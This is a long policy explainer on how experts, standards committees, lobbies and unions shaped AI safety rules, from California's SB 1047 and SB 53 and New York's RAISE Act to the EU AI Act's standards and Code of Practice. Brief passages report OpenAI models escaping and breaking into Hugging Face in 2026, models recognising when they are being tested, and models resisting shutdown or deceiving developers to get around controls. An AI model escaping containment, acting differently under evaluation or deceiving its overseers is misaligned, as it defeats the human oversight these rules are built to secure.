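California's SB 53 repeats some sentences from the report by Bommasani and colleagues almost word for word. They called whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing "key instruments to increase transparency". The legislature's findings include the same sentence but leave out third-party evaluations, according to AGORA's unofficial copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

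SB 53's rules for updating thresholds are even more clearly borrowed from the working group. The group listed three practical considerations: how early a developer can know that a rule covers it, how easily anyone can measure the threshold, and whether outsiders can verify the result. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider the same three, in the same order.

Other parts of SB 53 predate the group. SB 1047 had already included whistleblower protections, published safety plans and a public computing centre. The report may have mattered most by giving Newsom an approach he could support after his veto. But legislators also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, so the report alone doesn't explain his signature.

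Three business groups critical of the bill also quoted the report's warning about company-size thresholds to argue against the bill's revenue test, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They had a fair point, since the working group had noted that small developers can build dangerous models. A set of principles is easier for both sides to quote than a draft bill, which helps its authors stay out of the dispute but gives them little control over the result.

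### Why the International AI Safety Report makes no recommendations

The *International AI Safety Report* summarises evidence and does not recommend policies. More than 30 writers prepared the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), with guidance from over 100 experts. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated people to an advisory panel that gave only technical feedback. Companies such as OpenAI and Meta also reviewed drafts, but the writers had the final say.

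Such a mixed group would probably not have worked together if the report had recommended policies. China and the European Union can both nominate an expert to check claims about cyberattacks without agreeing on regulation. Hinton can advise on the same text as Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is sceptical of many forecasts of catastrophe. Bengio, the report's chair, has campaigned for SB 1047 and for licensing, and critics could easily dismiss a report that recommended either.

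The report's neutrality has limits. Choosing what to study is a judgement, and the second edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems. Many of the rights groups that objected to the Bletchley summit would have chosen differently. A British government agency also provides part of the report's secretariat. Avoiding recommendations did not keep every government involved, as the nominating countries named in the 2026 edition include China but not the United States.

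The International AI Safety Report does not recommend policies, so legislators who want to know what to do must look elsewhere. A California working group took its account of AI's abilities and dangers from the report's first edition, published in January 2025, and added its own policy principles. Some of that evidence therefore helped shape a state law within nine months. The agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bommasani helped write both and Bengio, who chaired the international report, reviewed the California draft.

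### What does the Association for Computing Machinery want?

Professional societies represent practitioners as well as academics. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), with about 100,000 members, is the largest in computing. In June 2023 its policy council published principles for generative AI. The council called for laws to limit the use of these systems where necessary to reduce harm, and said no high-risk system should operate without safeguards that include human involvement. It did not ask for a pause or for limits on training frontier models.

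The ACM's 2018 code of ethics is stricter in one respect. If members cannot reliably predict a system's future risks, they must keep reassessing those risks as people use it, or not deploy it. Frontier models are a good example of systems with such unpredictable risks. But the code binds individual members, not their employers, and the ACM's heaviest penalty is expulsion, which does not stop a programmer from working in the way that losing a licence stops a doctor from practising.

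Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, tested how far companies follow common professional advice to involve the people an AI system may affect. They reviewed 56 guidance documents that give this advice, from the ACM and 28 other organisations, then surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. Companies mostly consulted people for commercial reasons, such as pleasing customers or complying with rules. The researchers recruited most participants through a paid survey website, so the results are only a rough guide to practice at frontier developers.

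### Can academics study these companies independently?

Academics who want to test a frontier model usually need its developer's permission. Bommasani and colleagues reported that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so researchers who expose a flaw risk losing access or facing legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for protection from these penalties.

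Universities also lack the computing power to train comparable models. SB 53 provides for a public computing centre, preferably at the University of California, if the state funds it. That would make academics less dependent on companies. The university, which stood to gain from the bill, supported it.

Some academics also depend on technology companies for money. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found in 2020 that, among AI faculty at four leading universities who disclosed their funding, more than half had received some from large technology companies. They didn't show that the money changed anyone's views. Companies can also gain credibility by working with universities. IBM and Meta launched the AI Alliance with Berkeley, Cornell and Imperial College London among its founding members and collaborators. The alliance later supported a veto of SB 1047, though not every university involved necessarily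 wanted one.

Researchers can share a company's interests without receiving money from it. Li was concerned about open-weight models partly because universities could lose free products that they could not afford to make. An academic may sincerely oppose a rule on Meta because her laboratory relies on Meta's models.

### Do politicians act when experts agree?

Disagreement among experts gives politicians a reason to wait. In a letter to the speaker of California's Assembly, Democrats on the U.S. House Science Committee cited disagreement within the AI safety field over scope and definitions as one reason not to pass SB 1047.

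Expert agreement doesn't force policymakers to act. Bommasani and colleagues note that Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the United States did not require belts in new cars until 1968. In a 1984 poll, 65% of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Hinton and hundreds of other scientists signed a warning about extinction from AI in 2023, but President Trump called the idea a hoax in 2026.

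Newsom was easier to persuade because he already wanted some kind of law. He had written in his veto message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. The working group's report could help him decide what to sign, but it would not have obliged a governor who thought the state could wait to sign anything.

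## Who writes the technical standards that AI safety laws rely on?

Legislators often state a duty in a few words and leave engineers to work out what it means in practice. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that sells high-risk AI, such as software for ranking job applicants, must reduce the system's risks to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't say what that level is. Committees that include many technology company employees are writing the standards meant to make such duties workable.

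### Why legislators leave out the detail

The EU has divided this work between laws and standards since 1985. Product laws set "essential requirements" and European standards supply the technical detail, as the European Commission explained in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Engineers usually know more than legislators about testing, and a committee can revise a standard without a change to the law. The AI Act covers products as different as exam-marking software and medical devices, so it would be very long if it described every test.

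The AI Act is the first EU law to use harmonised standards to show that a product respects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). How much unequal treatment of job applicants a society should tolerate is a political question, unlike the amount of lead in a toy, which an engineer can measure.

Four bodies do most of the relevant work.

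| Body | Who takes part | What it writes | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the joint AI committee of two global standards organisations | Experts from national standards bodies, which vote | International standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on how an organisation manages AI | None, unless a law or contract adopts them |
| JTC 21, the joint AI committee of the European organisations CEN and CENELEC | Experts from European national bodies, which vote, plus consumer, union and other groups, which don't | European standards, including those for the AI Act | Presumption of compliance, once the Commission cites them |
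| IEEE, an international engineering society | Individual engineers and member companies | Technical and ethical standards, such as IEEE 7000 on ethics in system design | None, unless a law or contract adopts them |
| NIST, a US federal agency | Government scientists, who consult companies and the public | Tests, measurements and the AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 | Voluntary, though some state laws refer to them |

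American legislators rely on standards more loosely. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they take national and international standards into account, but not to follow any particular one. In Texas, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review can defend itself by showing that it substantially followed NIST's framework. NIST's work also depends on who is president. President Biden ordered the agency to write guidelines for safe AI, and President Trump revoked that order in 2025 (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, 2025).

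### How a European standard gains legal force

A harmonised standard normally goes through six stages.

1. The Commission sends a request. In May 2023, before the AI Act was law, it asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. It revised the request in 2025.
2. Working groups in JTC 21 write a draft. Members speak for themselves and their employers at this stage, not for their countries, and they try to reach consensus.
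3. National standards bodies collect public comments on the draft. This stage is called the enquiry.
4. The national bodies vote. Each one has a "mirror committee" of its own members that settles the national position.
5. The Commission checks the finished text against the Act. It can refuse the standard but has no power to rewrite the technical content.
6. The Commission cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption of compliance. The European Parliament and national governments can still object.

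Companies can ignore a harmonised standard and prove their compliance some other way. Few are likely to, because that means more work and less certainty.

The Commission gets involved before the fifth stage. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems, including with how detailed the requirements were. If a finished standard falls short, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead, though in February 2026 it had no plans to do so.

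### What becomes of the duty to manage risk

Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants would have to consider whether it unfairly ranks women lower. The Act doesn't specify which test the company should run or how large a gap between men's and women's results is acceptable.

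The first AI Act standard to reach the Official Journal, EN 18286, deals with part of this. It covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, which must include risk management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as specifying how AI providers should define, implement and maintain such a system. The hiring company therefore needs written procedures for assessing risk, testing the software, keeping records and dealing with incidents, and particular people responsible for them, all of which an auditor can check. JTC 21 has also been working on a separate standard for risk management.

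The company still has to decide how much bias is acceptable. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in AI standard-setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a standard might list steps for finding and correcting bias in data. A company could complete every step without removing the harm. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, acknowledged that standards tend to focus on process, which makes outcomes harder to enforce. If the company's tests show that men pass its screening somewhat more often than equally qualified women, the company is the first to judge whether that is tolerable, and it would lose money if it decided that it wasn't.

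The definition of "risk" also caused a dispute. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, American technology companies wanted JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001 for the quality management duty. That standard defines risk as risk to the organisation, so a company could have weighed applicants' rights against its own lost profit. A Microsoft employee had edited the text in SC 42 and was also JTC 21's editor for the subject. The European Commission ruled the international standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 wrote its own. The Commission's check worked in this case, but the dispute delayed the quality management standard by more than a year.

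### Who sits on the committees?

JTC 21 doesn't publish its membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory had to estimate it. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee and added others whom colleagues' posts or conference profiles described as members, finding 143 people in total.

Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society. Nearly a quarter of the company representatives worked for American corporations. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Huawei had four representatives each, while most European companies had one.

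The Commission said the committee had more than 200 members at the time, so the list was incomplete. The researchers saw no reason to think that some members were more likely than others to mention the committee online. But consultants, unlike civil servants, have an obvious reason to mention it, because advertising this kind of expertise wins them clients.

A later survey of members, run by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness in March 2025, gave the opposite result. The European Commission says the answers show that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" make up more than half of the experts. Some consultants, whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted with industry, may have called themselves independent. People who care about inclusiveness may also have been more likely to answer. Outsiders can't check the results because they are on a platform that only participants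 can use.

National committees control the votes, and they provide firmer evidence because some publish lists of their members. Britain's committee, which still takes part in European standard-setting after Brexit, had two members from civil society out of 89. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 members came from industry. In France, civil society had 4% of the places and academics and researchers had 18%, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count.

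Companies with offices in many countries can join several national committees at once. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries raising similar points in a meeting, which looked like consensus until "you realise they all have the same line manager". Camille Dornier, formerly of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also recalled employees of one company backing each other from different national delegations. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations. They had to present their national committee's agreed position, but they could argue for a position while the committee was deciding.

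Head counts probably understate the companies' influence. An official on one national committee said that about 20 people really followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. Most of those who can spend that much time on it have an employer who benefits from the result. The Commission replies that companies have to use these standards and have much of the knowledge needed to write them. That is true and would justify a large industry presence, but it doesn't justify hiding who employs the people taking part.

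### Special access for consumer groups and unions

A 2012 EU regulation gives four kinds of interest group a right to take part in European standard-setting. Four organisations represent them in JTC 21: ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, ECOS for environmental groups and Small Business Standards for small firms. None of these organisations can vote, but they can join the working groups and influence a draft before the vote.

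ANEC has experts in every working group, ETUC leads the inclusiveness task group, and Small Business Standards chairs the group responsible for the risk and quality management standards. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC says it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pressed for clear requirements. Outsiders can't tell which requirements it won because they don't have access to the drafts and minutes.

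Money is one limit on how much ANEC and ETUC can take part. On average the EU gives ANEC €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000, which must cover all their standards work, from toys to machinery. ETUC's grant would pay for only a handful of staff. Experts usually pay for their own travel. Many AI standards begin in SC 42, where these groups have no automatic right to take part, so following a text from the start would roughly double their costs.

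The work also takes a lot of time. ETUC's Natalia Giorgi said that attending the meetings and combining everyone's comments was a full-time job. One participant from a non-profit waited nine months to get access to the documents.

Secrecy may matter most to organisations that depend on public pressure. Participants must not reveal who else attended or whom they work for, and working documents must stay among the bodies involved. ETUC's public *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) covers JTC 21's work but refers readers to their national standards body for details because unfinished projects are confidential. Rights groups could quote a bad clause of the AI Act in an open letter while Parliament was debating it, but a union that finds a bad clause in a working draft has to argue against it within the committee.

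Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. It wanted the European Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and make consultants name their clients. The Commission answered that it didn't know who the experts worked for, and that drafts have no legal effect until it cites them. It added that applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would shut AI companies out of standard-setting. That is a good reason not to copy those rules in full, but publishing the names of experts' employers would not exclude anyone.

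The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, closed the case on November 25, 2026. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and said the Commission reviewed standards meaningfully before approving them. She also made non-binding suggestions for how the Commission could encourage more openness at the standards bodies.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

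The standards discussed so far mostly concern high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. For general-purpose models, including frontier ones, the AI Act relies on a Code of Practice until harmonised standards exist. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but the Act's duties still bind them, so a company that doesn't sign has to show the Commission that it meets those duties in another way.

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting from September 2024. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. Independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, including Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Bengio's involvement meant that the core safety argument was much more strongly represented here than in JTC 21.

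Model developers had workshops with the chairs that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory predicted in January 2025, when only early drafts existed, that the companies would do most of the work. That spring, it and LobbyControl concluded that large technology companies had enjoyed "structural advantages" from early on, as Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants to water down ambitions* reported. The AI Office had a practical reason to consult developers separately, since only they could say whether a measure would work inside their systems. But a developer can also call a measure unworkable because it is expensive, and no campaigners were there to question such claims.

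Rights groups also objected to the content of the March 2025 draft, which moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that companies must always assess to an optional list. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, left the process in protest. The final version, published in July 2025, names four risks that every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Companies must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide which ones count.

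Many rights groups therefore lost out in the drafting, while people worried about catastrophe succeeded. Frontier Model Forum members can leave autonomous behaviour out of their frameworks, but a company that signs the Code's safety and security chapter has to include loss of control in its framework.

The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer writes a safety framework and decides in advance what level of each risk it will accept. It then tests the model, adds safeguards and goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. It must send its reasoning to the AI Office and, with some exceptions, use independent outside evaluators. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. For a serious cybersecurity breach involving the model, it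 has five days to send a first report.

The chapter also requires a company to say who inside it is responsible for what. Commitment 8 divides these responsibilities into overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the arrangements work. This still needed explaining a year later, and in October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a guide with a checklist.

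OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, which is some evidence that the companies didn't get everything they wanted. But the developer still sets its own level of acceptable risk, much as the maker of hiring software does under Article 9.

### Late standards and the Digital Omnibus

The Commission originally wanted the high-risk standards in 2025. JTC 21 had more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). They were trying to agree on subjects that no standard had covered before. Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large companies were causing delay to keep work at the international level. They offered no proof, and the size and novelty of the task could explain much of the delay.

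In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to finish the standards by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to have a small group of experts complete six of the most delayed drafts, and allowed a standard to skip the final vote if the enquiry went well. Any comments from the enquiry would then wait for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The enquiry is the only stage open to the general public, so a standard could take legal effect before anyone had dealt with the public's objections. Several committee members warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

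EN 18286, a quality management standard for the EU AI Act, was ready in July 2026 and became a harmonised standard on October 14, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that it gives a presumption of compliance with only Article 17 of the Act. A standard on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does, was still a draft that summer.

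Duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Systems for uses such as hiring, credit and policing now have until December 2, 2027, and AI in products such as medical devices and toys has until August 2, 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that legislators' reasons for the delay included late standards and slow national authorities. They chose fixed dates, so further delays in JTC 21 won't automatically postpone the duties again.

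A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin may never have to comply, because the rules apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate rule. The postponement gives companies more than a year longer to sell systems on those terms. It did not change the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2, 2026.

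In October the Commission also proposed changing the standards system itself. It wants to cut the average time for writing a European standard from about six years to four, and to let companies rely on some interim results before a standard is finished, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). The proposal would also strengthen the standards bodies' duties to be open and to include civil society. Parliament and the member governments still have to approve it. Four years is still a long time in AI, since a committee that began work four years before the proposal would have started before ChatGPT existed.

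### Can a standard deal with loss of control?

Standards work best when experts already agree on how to test something. Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should include reproducible tests that show objectively whether a product complies. Nobody has such a test for whether a frontier model would resist being shut down. Researchers have also found that some models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

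Product rules usually require a company to show that a product is safe before selling it, which would have been too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach. The Code also requires signatories to assess risk during development.

People who favour standards can reply that many precautions don't depend on predicting what a model will do. The UN's scientific panel on AI partly blamed the Hugging Face breach on neglect of basic cybersecurity. Engineers know how to isolate a test computer, restrict what it can reach and record its activity, and a standard could require every developer to do this every time. Nuclear engineers can't test a meltdown in a working reactor either, so their standards cover containment, backup systems and staff procedures.

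This is a convincing case for standards on containment, security and incident reporting, but having a standard does not ensure that companies follow it. OpenAI had signed the Code a year before its models escaped, and the Commission could not yet issue fines. Standards also cannot settle whether anyone should build a particular model. A committee can describe how to test a model safely, but only a government can require a licence or order a pause.

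If European standards bodies write a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, it could replace the Code. A committee like JTC 21 might then decide how much loss-of-control risk is acceptable. A developer can send employees to such a committee through several national delegations, and the public can't see who they are.

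## What did these groups change in actual AI safety bills?

Lawmaking leaves a better public record than standard-setting. California's legislature publishes lists of the organisations for and against each bill, and its analysts often explain why the wording changed. An organisation's name on such a list shows only which side it took. A clause that changed to match the organisation's request is better evidence of influence, as is a decision-maker's account of what persuaded them. Dates can also rule influence out, because a letter that arrives after a vote can't have changed it.

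Four contests mattered most for American rules on frontier AI. Three were over state bills, and the fourth was over an attempt by Congress and the White House to override state laws.

| Contest | Main proposal | Non-specialist supporters | Non-specialist opponents | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Safety plans, tests, audits and a way to shut models down | Service employees' union, SAG-AFTRA, National Organization for Women | CalChamber, TechNet, Chamber of Progress | No new regulator; fines only after harm or an imminent threat | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |
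| SB 53, California | Published safety plans and incident reports | State labour federation, Common Sense Media | Same three, though two would have accepted an amended bill | No audits; smaller fines | Governor signed it in September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Safety plans, fast incident reports, no release of unreasonably risky models | Parents' groups | AI Alliance | Smaller fines; no rule against risky releases | Governor signed it in December 2025 |
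| Federal preemption | A ban on enforcing most state AI laws | Technology trade associations | Unions, state officials, child-safety groups, some conservatives | Exceptions for child-safety laws | Senate removed it by 99 to 1 in July 2025; later attempts continued |

### SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote SB 1047 to regulate models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train. In the version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) analysed in June, a developer had to have a safety plan and a way to shut the model down before it began training. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable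 risk of such harm.

In spring 2024, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's list of the bill's supporters included only one union, an ironworkers' council. Most of the other supporters were AI safety groups, startups and investors. By June, the service employees' union in California and the Latino Community Foundation also supported the bill. Two digital rights groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, would support the bill only with amendments.

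Meanwhile the list of opponents grew from nine to 19, almost all of them business groups. The opponents included associations of land title companies, fuel retailers and firms that put up roadside barricades, whose members were very unlikely to train a $100 million model. Business groups often sign each other's letters, so the list is better evidence of CalChamber's connections than of how many industries the bill would have affected.

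One non-specialist organisation did have a clause in SB 1047 that reflected its own concerns. Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power, was one of the bill's three sponsors, the groups that helped develop and promote it. It argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled the computing power and large models that startups needed. The clause would have made cloud companies and model developers publish uniform prices, but Wiener removed it in August. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin attributes the change to feedback from startups and larger companies. He worked for another sponsor, the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, so he had no reason to exaggerate what the companies had won.

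Anthropic had a clearer effect on the text than any outside group. In July, the company asked for changes to "broad pre-harm enforcement", meaning penalties on developers whose models had not yet hurt anyone. The August version limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

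Wiener also dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and the threat of perjury charges, which CalChamber's coalition had criticised as potential criminal liability. He told KQED that he made the changes largely to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Governor Gavin Newsom.

Weakening the bill did not gain it votes in the Senate. The Senate had passed the stronger version by 32 to 1 in May. It passed the weaker one by 29 to 9 in August, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. By then Google, Meta and OpenAI had written against the bill, and they still opposed it after it was weakened. Anthropic wrote that the benefits of the revised bill likely outweighed its costs.

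The best-known outside supporters backed the bill too late to affect either vote. SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, stayed out of the debate while the bill was in the legislature and first wrote to Newsom on September 9, according to Variety. The union described the bill's safeguards against cyberattacks and bioweapons, but the harms its members had suffered were fake pornographic images and stolen likenesses. Its general counsel, Jeffrey Bennett, said the union supported the bill because it had "experienced firsthand the dangers of one aspect of AI".

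Two women's groups also wrote to the governor, as The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reported. The National Organization for Women feared that the disasters experts warned of would disproportionately harm women and other vulnerable people. Its president, Christian Nunes, saw the bill as part of a wider effort to hold big technology companies accountable. Fund Her, which helps progressive women win office, came closest to the core safety argument when it described a race to build "the first independent thinking AI" and warned that guardrails would come too late once that happened.

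More than 125 people from the entertainment industry then reminded Newsom that they had voted for him. A week earlier, he had told the Los Angeles Times that his decision on such a divisive bill could depend on "who the last person on the call was" (*Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI*, 2024), but nobody has published a list of his calls. He had also just signed two other bills, both on the use of AI in entertainment, at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters. The union had already won the protections closest to its members' work, which may have made it easier for him to veto SB 1047.

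Newsom's veto message repeats two of the trade associations' arguments. CalChamber's coalition had said in spring that small models could be riskier than large ones, and in June that the bill regulated the technology instead of its high-risk uses. But other critics had used similar arguments, and Newsom was also hearing from Nancy Pelosi and eight House Democrats from California who wanted a veto. The associations' case was available to him and he agreed with much of it, but the resemblance doesn't show that he got it from them.

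CalChamber (2024) claimed the veto as a major policy win. That year Newsom vetoed 21 of the 51 bills that reached him over CalChamber's opposition, compared with fewer than one in five of all the bills he received. CalChamber's lobbying may not explain all of that difference, because business lobbies tend to oppose expensive bills and California had a large budget deficit.

### SB 53

In spring 2025, Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, proposed whistleblower protections and a public computing centre for AI research. The California Senate Judiciary Committee received no timely opposition, and the Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 in May. Wiener then added requirements for developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. By July, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and CalChamber and several technology associations opposed it unless amended,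 according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

In early September legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). No other official document from these four contests attributes changes to opponents so directly. Legislators dropped audits, cut fines, removed the attorney general's power to update which developers the law covered, and barred cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. Developers no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used only internally, though they still had to send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

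Opponents also got legislators to reduce what developers must report, weakening one of the provisions closest to the core safety argument. Several kinds of incident are now reportable only if they cause harm. Loss of control counts under its own heading only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without injuring anyone, so a similar escape would not qualify under that heading. It might qualify under another, which covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

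The concessions won over Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 a few days after legislators narrowed it. KQED thought the endorsement might help convince Newsom. Anthropic told legislators that the bill would formalise practices it and many other frontier developers already followed. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* also noted that most of the companies already shared safety documents, though inconsistently. SB 53 would require them to do so consistently and to follow their own policies.

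CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association did not change their official position. They still wanted clearer limits on a developer's responsibility for models that others had modified, and at least 60 days to correct a violation before paying a fine, but they got neither. The committee warned that some organisations may not have had time to react to the latest amendments, so its list may overstate the remaining opposition.

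Even so, the opposition was much smaller than the year before. The committee listed nine opponents, including those who would accept an amended bill, compared with 21 in June 2024. The National Federation of Independent Business and the state's manufacturers, for example, were no longer on the list. The most likely reason is that SB 53 was narrower. It put its main duties on only a few very large developers and had no equivalent of SB 1047's rule against releasing unreasonably risky models.

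More than 50 organisations supported the bill, including California's labour federation, the service employees' and ironworkers' unions, Common Sense Media, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the University of California. Oakland Privacy, which had wanted changes to SB 1047, gave this bill its full support.

The unions' backing did not bring the law much closer to their own agenda. The bill's only provision specifically for labour gives labour three of the 14 seats on the group planning the computing centre. The unions had an interest in this, but there is no public evidence that they asked for it or made it a condition of their support. Child-safety groups also backed the bill, but it addressed other dangers and did not give them rules on chatbots for children.

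The bill passed by such wide margins that it is hard to credit the result to any of these supporters. The Assembly approved it by 45 to 7 (California Legislature, 2025). Newsom's signature is better evidence against union influence than for it. Two weeks later he vetoed the workplace AI bill that the same labour federation had sponsored. His own working group had recommended much of SB 53's approach and a leading developer had endorsed the text, and either was a more obvious reason to sign than union support.

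### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. The New York bill, by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, was stricter. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California generally allowed 15 days. The bill protected whistleblowing contractors as well as employees, and fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It also barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

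Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide. IBM and Meta's AI Alliance campaigned against the bill with online advertisements. In December Hochul proposed replacing most of its text with language from California's new law. More than 150 parents, some of whom had lost children after harm they blamed on chatbots or social media, asked her to sign the original bill.

Hochul and the legislature's leaders agreed on a weaker version, and she signed the bill later that month on that basis. The new version cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and dropped the rule against unreasonably risky releases. It kept New York's 72-hour deadline and added an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

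The parents did not get the one thing they had asked for. They may have made an outright veto harder, particularly for a governor facing re-election, but Hochul has not said so. The influence of California's SB 53 is much easier to see, because New York copied much of its wording and its $1 million fine. Business groups had won that lower fine in California, so their lobbying there also helped shape New York's law. The chance to influence other states' laws is one reason an association may fight hard over a state bill even when it expects to lose the final vote.

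### The Senate's vote of 99 to 1

Congress nearly made both state bills pointless before they were finished. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill, which passed by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband funding, so that states that kept regulating AI could lose it.

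Unions objected to the ban on state-level AI accountability laws mainly on behalf of workers. The AFL-CIO and 29 national unions, including those of teachers, actors, nurses and car workers, asked senators to remove it. In the AFL-CIO's *Unions Urge Senators to Remove Ban on State-Level AI Accountability Laws*, they cited workplace surveillance, firing by algorithm, manipulated wages and deepfakes. They also warned of "dangerous experimentation with AI-enabled automation systems", but did not mention frontier models escaping human control.

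State officials opposed the ban to protect their own powers. Forty attorneys general from both parties objected in May, and about 260 state legislators followed in June. On June 27, 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas asked congressional leaders to drop the ban. Child-safety groups, including Common Sense Media, warned that it would block state laws on chatbots and sexual deepfakes. Steve Bannon, who has a large audience among Trump's supporters, attacked the ban as a gift to big technology companies.

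Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, made the decisive move. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed on a five-year ban with exceptions for some laws on child safety and people's likenesses. She abandoned the deal the next day because, she said, it could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, in proposing to remove the ban.

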